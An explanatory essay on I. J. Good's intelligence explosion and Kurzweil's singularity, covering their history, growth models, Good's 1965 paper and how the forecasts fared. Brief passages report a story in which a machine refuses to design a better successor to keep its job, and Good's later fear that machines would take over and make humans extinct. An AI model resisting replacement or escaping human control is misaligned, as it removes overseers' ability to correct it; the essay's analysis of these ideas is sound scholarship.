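# Kurzweil's Singularity and Good's Intelligence Explosion as Computational Accounts of Superintelligence, and the Objections to Them

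## What do "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly. An intelligence explosion is one way such a period might come about. People build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a still more intelligent one, and the process repeats rapidly until it produces superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level. The British statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in 1965, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity famous with a 2005 book. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, although Good and Kurzweil argued from different premises.

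### A short history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no definite value, such as zero for 1/x. The word's use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, but only through a secondhand account. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation they had about ever faster technical change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

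In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He argued that such a machine would also be better than humans at designing machines, and so would set off an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

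Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that founded artificial intelligence, proposed a timetable in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He listed milestones from a general theory of problem solving to machines with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community, and wrote equations for the final stage. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had already applied the word "singularity" to the idea in a 1983 magazine article. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

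Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) projected the growth of computing into the twenty-first century. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argued that technology, especially computing, improves exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth also increases. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the term "singularity" and predicted that it would occur in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept that date.

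Academic philosophers mostly ignored these ideas until David Chalmers took them up. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses "AI+" for an artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. According to *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the paper was the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject. It received more than twenty commissioned commentaries, including one by Kurzweil.

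### Three ideas under one word

Kurzweil, Vinge and Good described different events. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on artificial intelligence who takes part in the debate, sorted the discussion into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much the coming decades will change. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and forecasters can use them to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. This reasoning does not require a machine that designs machines.

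Vinge's idea takes its name from the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes. Human brains have so far produced all social and technical progress, and the idea is that the future will be different in kind once something more intelligent takes over that work. The strong version of the claim is that the future becomes completely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being as intelligent as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played chess as well as it does. The example doesn't fully support the strong claim, because a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's individual moves can still safely predict that it will beat him.

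Good's intelligence explosion is a feedback process. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that increases intelligence also improves our ability to increase it further. Yudkowsky, who counts himself in the intelligence explosion school, compares the strong version of this idea to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

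The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the long-running trend of doubling computing power, to the year 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Nobody can make that forecast if Vinge is right, and it is wrong if Good is right, because progress would no longer follow the old trend once machines were doing the research.

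The division works less well for sorting people, since all three ideas appear in Vinge's short 1993 talk. Vinge bases his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also describes more intelligent minds creating still more intelligent ones at shorter and shorter intervals, and calls this "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. Chalmers, for his own purposes, reserves "singularity" for Good's explosion, whether or not anything in it becomes infinite.

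### The speed explosion

Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, a runaway rise in processing speed with no change in what the machines compute. He credits the argument to Solomonoff. Yudkowsky's early web essay *Staring Into The Singularity* (1996) summarizes it in a few lines, which Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) quotes at length.

Say that computing speed doubles every two years, and that each doubling costs human engineers two years of work. Artificial intelligences of human ability now take over the engineering, and they run on the computers they design. Their first doubling still takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work fits into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then a month and a half. The total is

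2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years.

The first doubling takes two of the four years, the second takes one, and each later doubling takes half the remaining time. The running total gets arbitrarily close to four years without exceeding it, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time.

Chalmers and Hutter both accept that physics rules out the infinity. Chalmers argues that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped at those limits would still have gone very far. A more ordinary weakness is the assumption that all the work speeds up with the thinking. Suppose that each doubling also needs six months to build a chip factory, and that faster thinking cannot shorten this time. The intervals are then two and a half years, one and a half years, one year, nine months, and so on, approaching six months. Growth is still fast, but it does not reach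 infinity at any date. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by what must improve to keep progress accelerating. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs improvements in chip production too, where building new factories causes the longest delays.

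Chalmers considers the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent, meaning that either could happen without the other. To illustrate speed alone, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and thought that many speculations about superintelligence went no further than that. Hutter doubts that the inhabitants of a simulated world could feel any explosion if everything in it sped up uniformly. Intelligence could also increase without a gain in speed if each machine in a line took ten years to design a more capable successor that ran on equally fast hardware. Chalmers separates the two by definition, stipulating that a gain in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as a gain in intelligence.

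The two can also happen together. In Chalmers's example, a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each generation takes as much calendar time as in Yudkowsky's series, so infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the four years are up, speed has risen 1,024-fold but intelligence only about 2.6-fold. Calling a machine "10% more intelligent" also assumes a scale on which percentages of intelligence mean something.

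### Four kinds of growth

Accounts of the singularity draw on several kinds of growth that are easy to confuse. In the table each quantity starts at 1.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | infinite |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no value |

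Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, here two. Under double exponential growth, the number of doublings per year also doubles each year, from one in the table's first year to eight in its fourth. The hyperbolic column follows the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the year. It matches every doubling in Yudkowsky's series, reaching 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half.

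For three years the hyperbolic quantity never exceeds the linear one, but it goes to infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's account has an exponent that itself grows exponentially. This gives double exponential growth, which has a finite value in every year and therefore no singularity in the mathematical sense. A date like 2045 must then come from a threshold that someone has chosen on the curve.

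Solomonoff's equations of 1985 show how exponential growth can turn hyperbolic. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start. Money spent at a rate *R* buys artificial researchers, so that

d*c*/d*t* = *R**x*.

The researchers in turn make computing cheaper, at a proportional rate that depends on how many of them there are:

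d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A**c*.

With *c* fixed at 1, that second equation is ordinary exponential improvement, and Solomonoff chose *A* to give a doubling every four years. With *c* free to grow, the pair reduces to

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because *c* grows in proportion to *c*², it reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas growth in proportion to *c* would only be exponential. Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025 a set of machines equal to the whole community would cost 100 million dollars. If people spent ten million dollars a year from then on, *c* would become infinite about eleven years later. At a tenth of that spending, it would take more than twenty-one years.

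He did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid nearby. He identified the endless fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption, and claimed only a growth factor of at least 100 over the eleven years. His model increases the number of artificial researchers and their computing power, but not the intelligence of any individual researcher.

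### Two kinds of complexity

Computing power is useless without a program to run. Whether people could find and run a program for superintelligence depends on two measures, both called "complexity".

*Algorithmic complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Patterned wallpaper has low complexity because a program can describe one motif and repeat it. A telephone directory has high complexity because hardly any program much shorter than the directory can reproduce all its numbers. Ray Solomonoff also helped to found this field. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, writes that he invented the related idea of algorithmic probability in 1960.

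*Computational complexity* is how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, a delivery driver might want the shortest round trip through a number of towns. For ten towns there are 181,440 possible trips, and a computer can check them all in a moment. For twenty there are about 61 million billion. There are better methods than checking every trip, but no known method always finds the shortest one without the time rising steeply as towns are added.

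The driver's problem also shows that the two measures can differ greatly. A program that lists every trip and keeps the shortest is only a few lines long, so its algorithmic complexity is tiny, but as stops are added it soon takes too long for any computer to run. A short program for intelligence might likewise exist but take too long to run to be useful.

### The computational account

A computational account of superintelligence is the view that superintelligence follows from enough computing power running a suitable algorithm. It has three parts:

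- Intelligence is a quantity, of which one system can have more than another.
- Computing power and algorithms produce it.
- It can therefore grow as they grow.

Supporters of the intelligence explosion thesis sometimes define intelligence as a quantity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used, where optimization power is roughly the ability to bring about what one prefers. This definition fits awkwardly with the rest of the account because, if computing power counts as a resource, a machine that doubles its hardware but achieves only 50% more becomes less intelligent.

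The last part also does not follow from the other two alone. A wheat harvest is a quantity, and fertiliser helps to produce it, but doubling the fertiliser does not double the harvest.

Someone can expect an intelligence explosion while rejecting the computational account. Chalmers says the idea doesn't require an artificial intelligence to be a computational system, and one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence is the biological improvement of the human brain. Someone who accepts the account may still doubt the explosion if they expect people to keep designing every new machine themselves and progress to continue at its usual pace.

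Good and Kurzweil are both widely read as holding all three parts, but whether either man held the whole account needs to be checked against what he wrote. Good, for example, says in the second sentence of his paper that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, a requirement that faster computers alone would not meet.

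## What did Good argue, and how much of it rests on computing power?

Good's famous argument for an intelligence explosion takes up three sentences of a paper more than fifty pages long. He gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963, finished a draft of the paper in April 1963, and published it two years later in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. About four pages discuss ultraintelligent machines and what they would be worth, while some forty more discuss communication, memory and meaning, which the famous passage doesn't mention.

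### The argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. He adds one premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Few people would dispute the premise. Good's conclusion follows mostly from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which already includes skill at designing machines. A machine that was brilliant at everything except engineering would not count as ultraintelligent. Good does not mention computing power in the argument, which would apply just as well to a machine made of living tissue.

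If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than they do, it can design a machine better than itself, because it is their best work. This assumes that the machine designs better than whoever built it. But Good compares it only with individual people, and a large organization would probably have built it.

Good considered one way the process might stop, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, which assumes that more equipment would make it more intelligent.

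### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers gives the argument a fuller form. He uses "AI" for an artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and adds a time limit and an escape clause to each premise:

- There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.

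It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is much looser than Good's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban on the research. But if AI+ systems tried hard and could not design anything better, that would not count as a defeater, and the third premise would be false.

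Good's famous passage supports only that third premise, and only in part. Chalmers considers a sequence in which a designer, AI₀, creates the first AI+ system, AI₁, which creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. He needs each system to be more intelligent than its designer by at least the gap between AI₀ and AI₁. He therefore assumes that a system significantly more intelligent than its designer can always create something significantly more intelligent than its designer could.

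Good does not defend this assumption. He makes it plausible that AI₂ will be better than AI₁, but he doesn't show how much better. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the series could continue forever without intelligence rising above a modest level, just as the shrinking intervals in the speed explosion never add up to more than four years. Chalmers considers the most crucial assumption in the argument to be that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, which he calls the proportionality thesis.

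The series must also be fast, because gains of constant size would hardly amount to an explosion if each took fifty years. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Good expected computers to have a large speed advantage, but he did not use it to show that the explosion would be quick. In Chalmers's version, then, computing power explains the pace of the series, but the series still needs design ability to continue.

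### The price of a brain

Computing power matters much more to Good's case that people could build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

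He gives no calculation for this figure, although his step from AI to AI+ depends on it. Chalmers defends the same step with *extendible* methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, since its designers can refine it or train it for longer. Copying a brain is not clearly extendible, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent.

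This is a difficulty for Good's proposal that doubling the cost of a simulated man could produce ultraintelligence. He estimated that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of all the neurons of a whole man, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. That sum buys ten billion neurons, twice the five billion he attributed to the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Another hundred billion dollars would buy a second simulated man, or a larger brain that nobody knows how to connect. To produce ultraintelligence, the extra money would have to pay for something other than copying.

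Good did not expect anyone to provide even the first hundred billion. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and, using that sum as a unit, valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of one Keynes, or £100 million, which is well under 1% of the price of his simulated man.

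His case for a highly parallel machine also starts from numbers. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and he estimated that their pulse rate would probably be about a million times the brain's. But the cortex has five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all working at the same time. If a computer and a neuron each perform one operation per pulse, the brain still performs 5,000 times as many operations per second (five billion divided by a million). Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with vast numbers of parts working at once. He suggested linking neighboring artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, and strengthening a connection by tuning its transmitter and receiver more accurately to each other.

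He then weakened the conclusion by noting that neurons are unreliable, so the brain may need many spare ones, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. He also mentioned an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as humans, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent, which would be a serious possibility if neuron count measured intelligence.

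### Why hardware alone is not enough

Much later in the paper, Good gives his clearest statement of what computing power can replace, claiming that money and complication can substitute for ingenuity in design. A well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be "educable to ultra-intelligence", and a much more carelessly designed one might do equally well with 10¹³ components, 10,000 times as many.

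Good also uses a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb to explain why some design is indispensable. Hebb proposed that a thought or a word corresponds to a *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that are active together for about half a second. In his original version, neurons could excite but not inhibit one another. The psychologist Milner pointed out that activity would then spread until a single assembly filled the cortex. Such a brain could have only one thought, however many neurons it had. The remedy was to add inhibition, which is a change of design.

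Good's own contribution was the *subassembly*, a smaller and more tightly connected group of neurons that typically stays active for about ten seconds after the whole assembly has died down. Two thoughts are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, and the subassemblies still active at any moment help determine the next thought.

He illustrates this with the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. One digit is not enough to determine the next, since pi begins 3.14159, where the first 1 is followed by 4 and the second by 5. Six digits might be enough if no run of six occurs twice in the stretch he had memorized. The run 415926, for example, is followed by 5. If the subassemblies of each digit fade at different rates, those still active will indicate which digits came up recently and in what order, so Aitken can recall the next digit.

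### The economy of meaning

The high price of hardware is also Good's stated reason for studying meaning. He argues that people store the meaning of what they hear, and usually forget the wording, because this saves space and effort. An ultraintelligent machine would need to make the same saving.

Suppose every proposition can be expressed in 100 ways, and a brain stores each wording separately. "The ferry leaves at noon" and "the noon ferry is the one to catch" might be two wordings of one proposition. To connect that proposition in every form to another one, about the fare, the brain needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between wordings, but it needs only one link if it stores meanings instead.

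For a larger case, take 1,000 propositions with 5,000 associated pairs among them:

| | Storing wordings | Storing meanings | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items stored | 100,000 | 1,000 | factor of 100 |
| Associations stored | 50 million | 5,000 | factor of 10,000 |

Good admits that the figure of 100 is a pure guess. The larger saving matters more for recall, because remembering a fact usually requires having several related facts in mind.

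The calculation leaves out the work of getting from a sentence to its meaning. If the machine looked meanings up in a list of all the wordings, the list would have 100,000 entries and the saving in items would disappear. Most of the saving in associations would remain, since 100,000 entries plus 5,000 links is still far less than 50 million. To get both savings, the machine has to work out the meaning of a sentence it has not stored.

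Good also suggests a way to represent what a statement means to a particular person or machine. Let *A* be the next assembly to become active, and let *C* stand for the preceding thoughts and the current state of mind. The meaning of statement *s* is then approximately the set of values, over every possible *A* and *C*, of

log [ P(*A* given *C* and being told that *s* is true) / P(*A* given *C* and being told that *s* is false) ].

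So the meaning of a statement is the difference it makes to what the hearer is likely to think next. Good did not simply compare being told *s* with being told nothing, because someone who already believed *s* would hardly react to hearing it, even though the statement would mean just as much to them.

Good treated meaning as part of the machine's computation, a way of using limited hardware efficiently, so a critic who says he ignored it is mistaken.

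### Recall and learning

Good did not worry much about storage. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and the computers of the early 1960s could already hold that many. He was more impressed by recall, the ability to find the right memory from a few clues.

A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and no practicable sample of language would be large enough to estimate how strongly every pair is associated by counting. People also recognize associations they have never encountered. They can connect "ferry" with "fare", for example, because they know that "bus" goes with "fare" and that ferries and buses are both vehicles. Good said that one of the most vital problems in designing the machine was ensuring that its network would form general concepts like "vehicle", and he did not claim to have solved it.

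Computing power was also an obstacle to searching documents. One of Good's proposals gives each index term and each document a list of numbers, calculated from how often the terms occur in the documents. The correlation between a term's list and a document's list shows how relevant the term is to the document. Good thought this method required an exceedingly large amount of calculation.

Good proposed educating the machine with rewards and punishments, much as one teaches a child. Each artificial connection would have a few possible strengths. A connection would have a small chance of moving up one step after successful use, and of moving down one after long disuse. He wanted these changes to be rare and random because the strengths would otherwise vary too quickly for the machine to be useful. He also recommended giving the machine senses and perhaps artificial limbs, so that a human teacher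 could understand what it was doing.

Good thought that a baby's first grasp of objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development. If so, he wrote, most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. His belief that the hard part came well before human intelligence helps explain his optimism about doubling the cost. He wanted better theory to reach ape-level intelligence, and warned that without it the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive.

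### How the forecasts turned out

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Ordinary processors reached a billion cycles per second around 2000, about twenty years later than he had forecast.

His estimates of the necessary hardware varied widely. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a short biography, includes his 1962 forecast that by 1978 a machine of a million units might be large enough to model the cerebral cortex, especially with additional slow storage. The two examples in his 1965 paper have a billion and ten trillion components. He may not have meant the same thing by "unit" and "component", but a range this wide could not have supported a precise date.

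He predicted the kind of machine more accurately. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel, trained partly by reinforcement and highly skilled in language. Today's large language models fit this description. They are neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, they write fluently, and developers commonly use reinforcement in the later stages of training.

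The resemblance has limits. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, which is very different from teaching a child. The training process calculates a small adjustment for each connection instead of leaving the change to chance. Developers also did not need a theory of subassemblies. Success with the design does not confirm the intelligence explosion, because that depends on what such machines can contribute to building their successors.

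Good's interest in neural networks went back to the perceptron, an early network that learned to recognize simple patterns. He evaluated it as a consultant to IBM in 1958–59, according to the IEEE Computer Society. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat quotes Good as saying that he had thought neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

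### Good's change of mind

The 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but Good already saw dangers in it. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition. He also wrote that the machine's value would be enormous but that "the sign is uncertain", and that the human race might become redundant. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected the machine within a few decades and suggested founding an association to deal with its dangers.

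By 1998 Good had become much more pessimistic. He received the Computer Pioneer Award that year and submitted a biographical note written in the third person. In it he recalled his paper's opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He believed international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

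The evidence for this note comes from Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy of the note after Good's death. According to Barrat, nobody read it aloud at the award ceremony, and probably only Pendleton knew that it existed. Barrat quotes the relevant lines directly, so the wording does not depend on anyone's memory, but the award profile does not include them.

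As Pendleton remembered it, Good changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The change is narrower in the lines Barrat quotes, where Good no longer expected the machines to save humanity but did not withdraw his argument that they would surpass it.

### How far the charge fits

The charge that Good reduced intelligence to computing power is strongest where he moves from ordinary human intellect to ultraintelligence. He says this step would double the cost, but doesn't explain what the extra money would buy. His suggestion that 10,000 times more components could make up for careless design also supports the charge, as does his description of a machine that improves itself with new equipment.

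The charge that Good relied on computing power alone is mostly wrong for the earlier stage, up to human intelligence. He thought that building such a machine would also require a theory of how networks form concepts, a suitable way of learning and a long education for the machine. His view of the mind was still broadly computational, since he thought a machine could have all of these. But he did not believe that a large enough computer would become intelligent without them, and he used Hebb's theory to show how a badly designed network could fail at any size.

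Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that does better than any human at every intellectual task, which does not require a numerical scale. An intelligence explosion needs more than this ranking, because the improvements must not become too small, and Good gives no reason to expect that they won't. His central inference is about how well a more intelligent machine can design its successor, so objections to equating intelligence with hardware leave it largely unaffected. The inference would still lack a defense even if hardware were free.

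## How does Kurzweil get from cheaper computing to superintelligence?

Kurzweil starts with the falling price of calculation, a much earlier point than Good, whose argument starts with a machine that can already design better machines. Kurzweil claims that computing power per dollar grows faster than exponentially, and he works out when $1,000 will buy the computing power of a human brain. He then argues that machines with that much hardware will equal human intelligence and then surpass it. He supports his claim about computing power with equations and a century of data, but his claim about intelligence depends on a separate forecast about software.

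### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that every evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because each stage produces better tools for the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money, so the rate of growth itself increases.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. It plots how many instructions per second each machine delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up multiplies the quantity by ten, but the line for Kurzweil's machines curved upward.

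Kurzweil's chart begins long before Moore's law, which applies only to chips. He counts five *paradigms*, or basic technologies, of computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expects each paradigm to improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, with a new one taking over before growth stops.

### The equations

The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns this idea into mathematics. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost, and let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge,

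*V* = *c*₁*W*,

and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power,

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so it grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it.

Kurzweil then adds the resources *N* that people devote to computing, which he assumes also grow exponentially, as *N* = *c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, because there is more hardware and each dollar's worth of it is more powerful:

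d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*) *W*.

If *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp[ (*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)(exp(*c*₄*t*) − 1) ].

This is double exponential growth. The 2001 essay's solution mistakenly contains *t*² where the second exponential should be, so its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

The most important assumption is that computing power (*V*) is proportional to knowledge (*W*). Kurzweil gives no unit for knowledge and no measurements of it, so nobody can check whether twice the knowledge produces twice the computing power. The assumption also lets you remove *W* from the simpler model, which reduces it to d*V*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*V*. This equation only restates that computing power grows exponentially.

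The result depends on Kurzweil's assumption that computing power grows in proportion to knowledge. If it grew with the square root of knowledge instead, doubling it would require four times as much knowledge. The simpler model would then produce linear growth, and the model with growing resources would produce an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a faster algorithm that each double computing power would together quadruple it. But engineers may find the easy improvements first, and then each later one would need more knowledge than the last. If computing power grew more than proportionally with knowledge, it would reach infinity at a finite date, a result Kurzweil rejects because matter and energy are finite.

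Kurzweil also leaves human engineers out of the equations and assumes that spending keeps rising exponentially. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes the law as a claimed proof that the Singularity is inevitable. But the mathematics proves only that growth is double exponential if all these assumptions hold.

### The fitted formula

Kurzweil's dates come from a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century data. If *S* is the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys, then

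log₁₀ *S* = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

For 1900, the exponent is zero, so the right-hand side is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys 10⁻⁵ cps, or about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2023, the exponent is 1.23. Since 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.505, the right-hand side is 27.03 − 11 = 16.03. $1,000 therefore buys about 10¹⁶ cps, Kurzweil's figure for one human brain.

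| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years | |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months | one brain for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 9 months | one brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months | all human brains for $1,000 |

For the last row he multiplies 10¹⁶ by ten billion people.

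The formula does not agree with the equations, which make the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending. In the formula, that rate rises only 3.4-fold in a century, but spending rose far more. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a computer industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by the time Kurzweil wrote the book. A dollar of spending must therefore have added much less to the growth rate in 2000 than in 1950, which the equations' fixed constants do not allow.

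### How many calculations does a brain perform?

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he later rounded to 10¹⁶.

By 2005 Kurzweil described 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough for a *functional* simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does without copying how every cell does it. Some of the support comes from the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, whose job is well understood. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compared the retina with computer vision programs and concluded that it does the work of a billion instructions per second. He took the brain to be 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, reasoned similarly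 and reached a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Kurzweil chose a higher figure to be cautious.

All these estimates assume that the rest of the brain resembles the part someone has measured. The retina detects edges and motion, but nobody knows whether a gram of brain tissue that plans a journey needs the same amount of calculation.

A finer simulation would also reproduce the complicated way signals combine within each neuron. Kurzweil estimates 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections per neuron, 10² signals per second on each connection and 10³ calculations per signal, for a total of 10¹⁹ calculations per second (cps). He thinks this much detail would be needed to copy a particular person's mind but not to produce human-level intelligence.

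He also argues that large errors in these figures hardly affect his dates. By his formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁹ cps in about 2031, less than nine years after it buys 10¹⁶. But the gap is this short only if computing power per dollar grows as fast as he says. If it doubled every two and a half years, a thousandfold increase would take 25 years.

### What happened by 2023

According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentary on Kurzweil's forecasts, $1,000 of computing in 2023 was two orders of magnitude short of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, even on his own data. Kurzweil's figure for a Google computer from that year is 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. His formula gives that value for 2017, about six years before the computer reached it.

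Six years is a small error for such a long forecast, but the gap is a more serious problem for Kurzweil's claim that growth is double exponential. If computing power per dollar had kept doubling every 1.2 years, the formula's rate for 2000, it would have reached about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ by 2023. The Google computer provides a tenth of that. Growth after 2000 was therefore slower than an ordinary exponential at that rate, but Kurzweil's theory requires it to be faster.

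Specialized hardware does not explain the gap. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil based his figures for 2000 onward on the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Google designed its machine for neural networks, so the machine's score already includes this kind of saving.

Independent figures show the same pattern. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, collects estimates of the price of computing. One shows a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or a doubling every 1.2 years, which fits Kurzweil's curve well. More recent analyses find a doubling time of two to three years. The post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* acknowledges this and still defends Kurzweil, adding a recent graphics card to his chart and arguing that the trend continued essentially unabated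 until 2023. But the chart covers about twenty powers of ten, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up only a tenth of its height and is easy to overlook.

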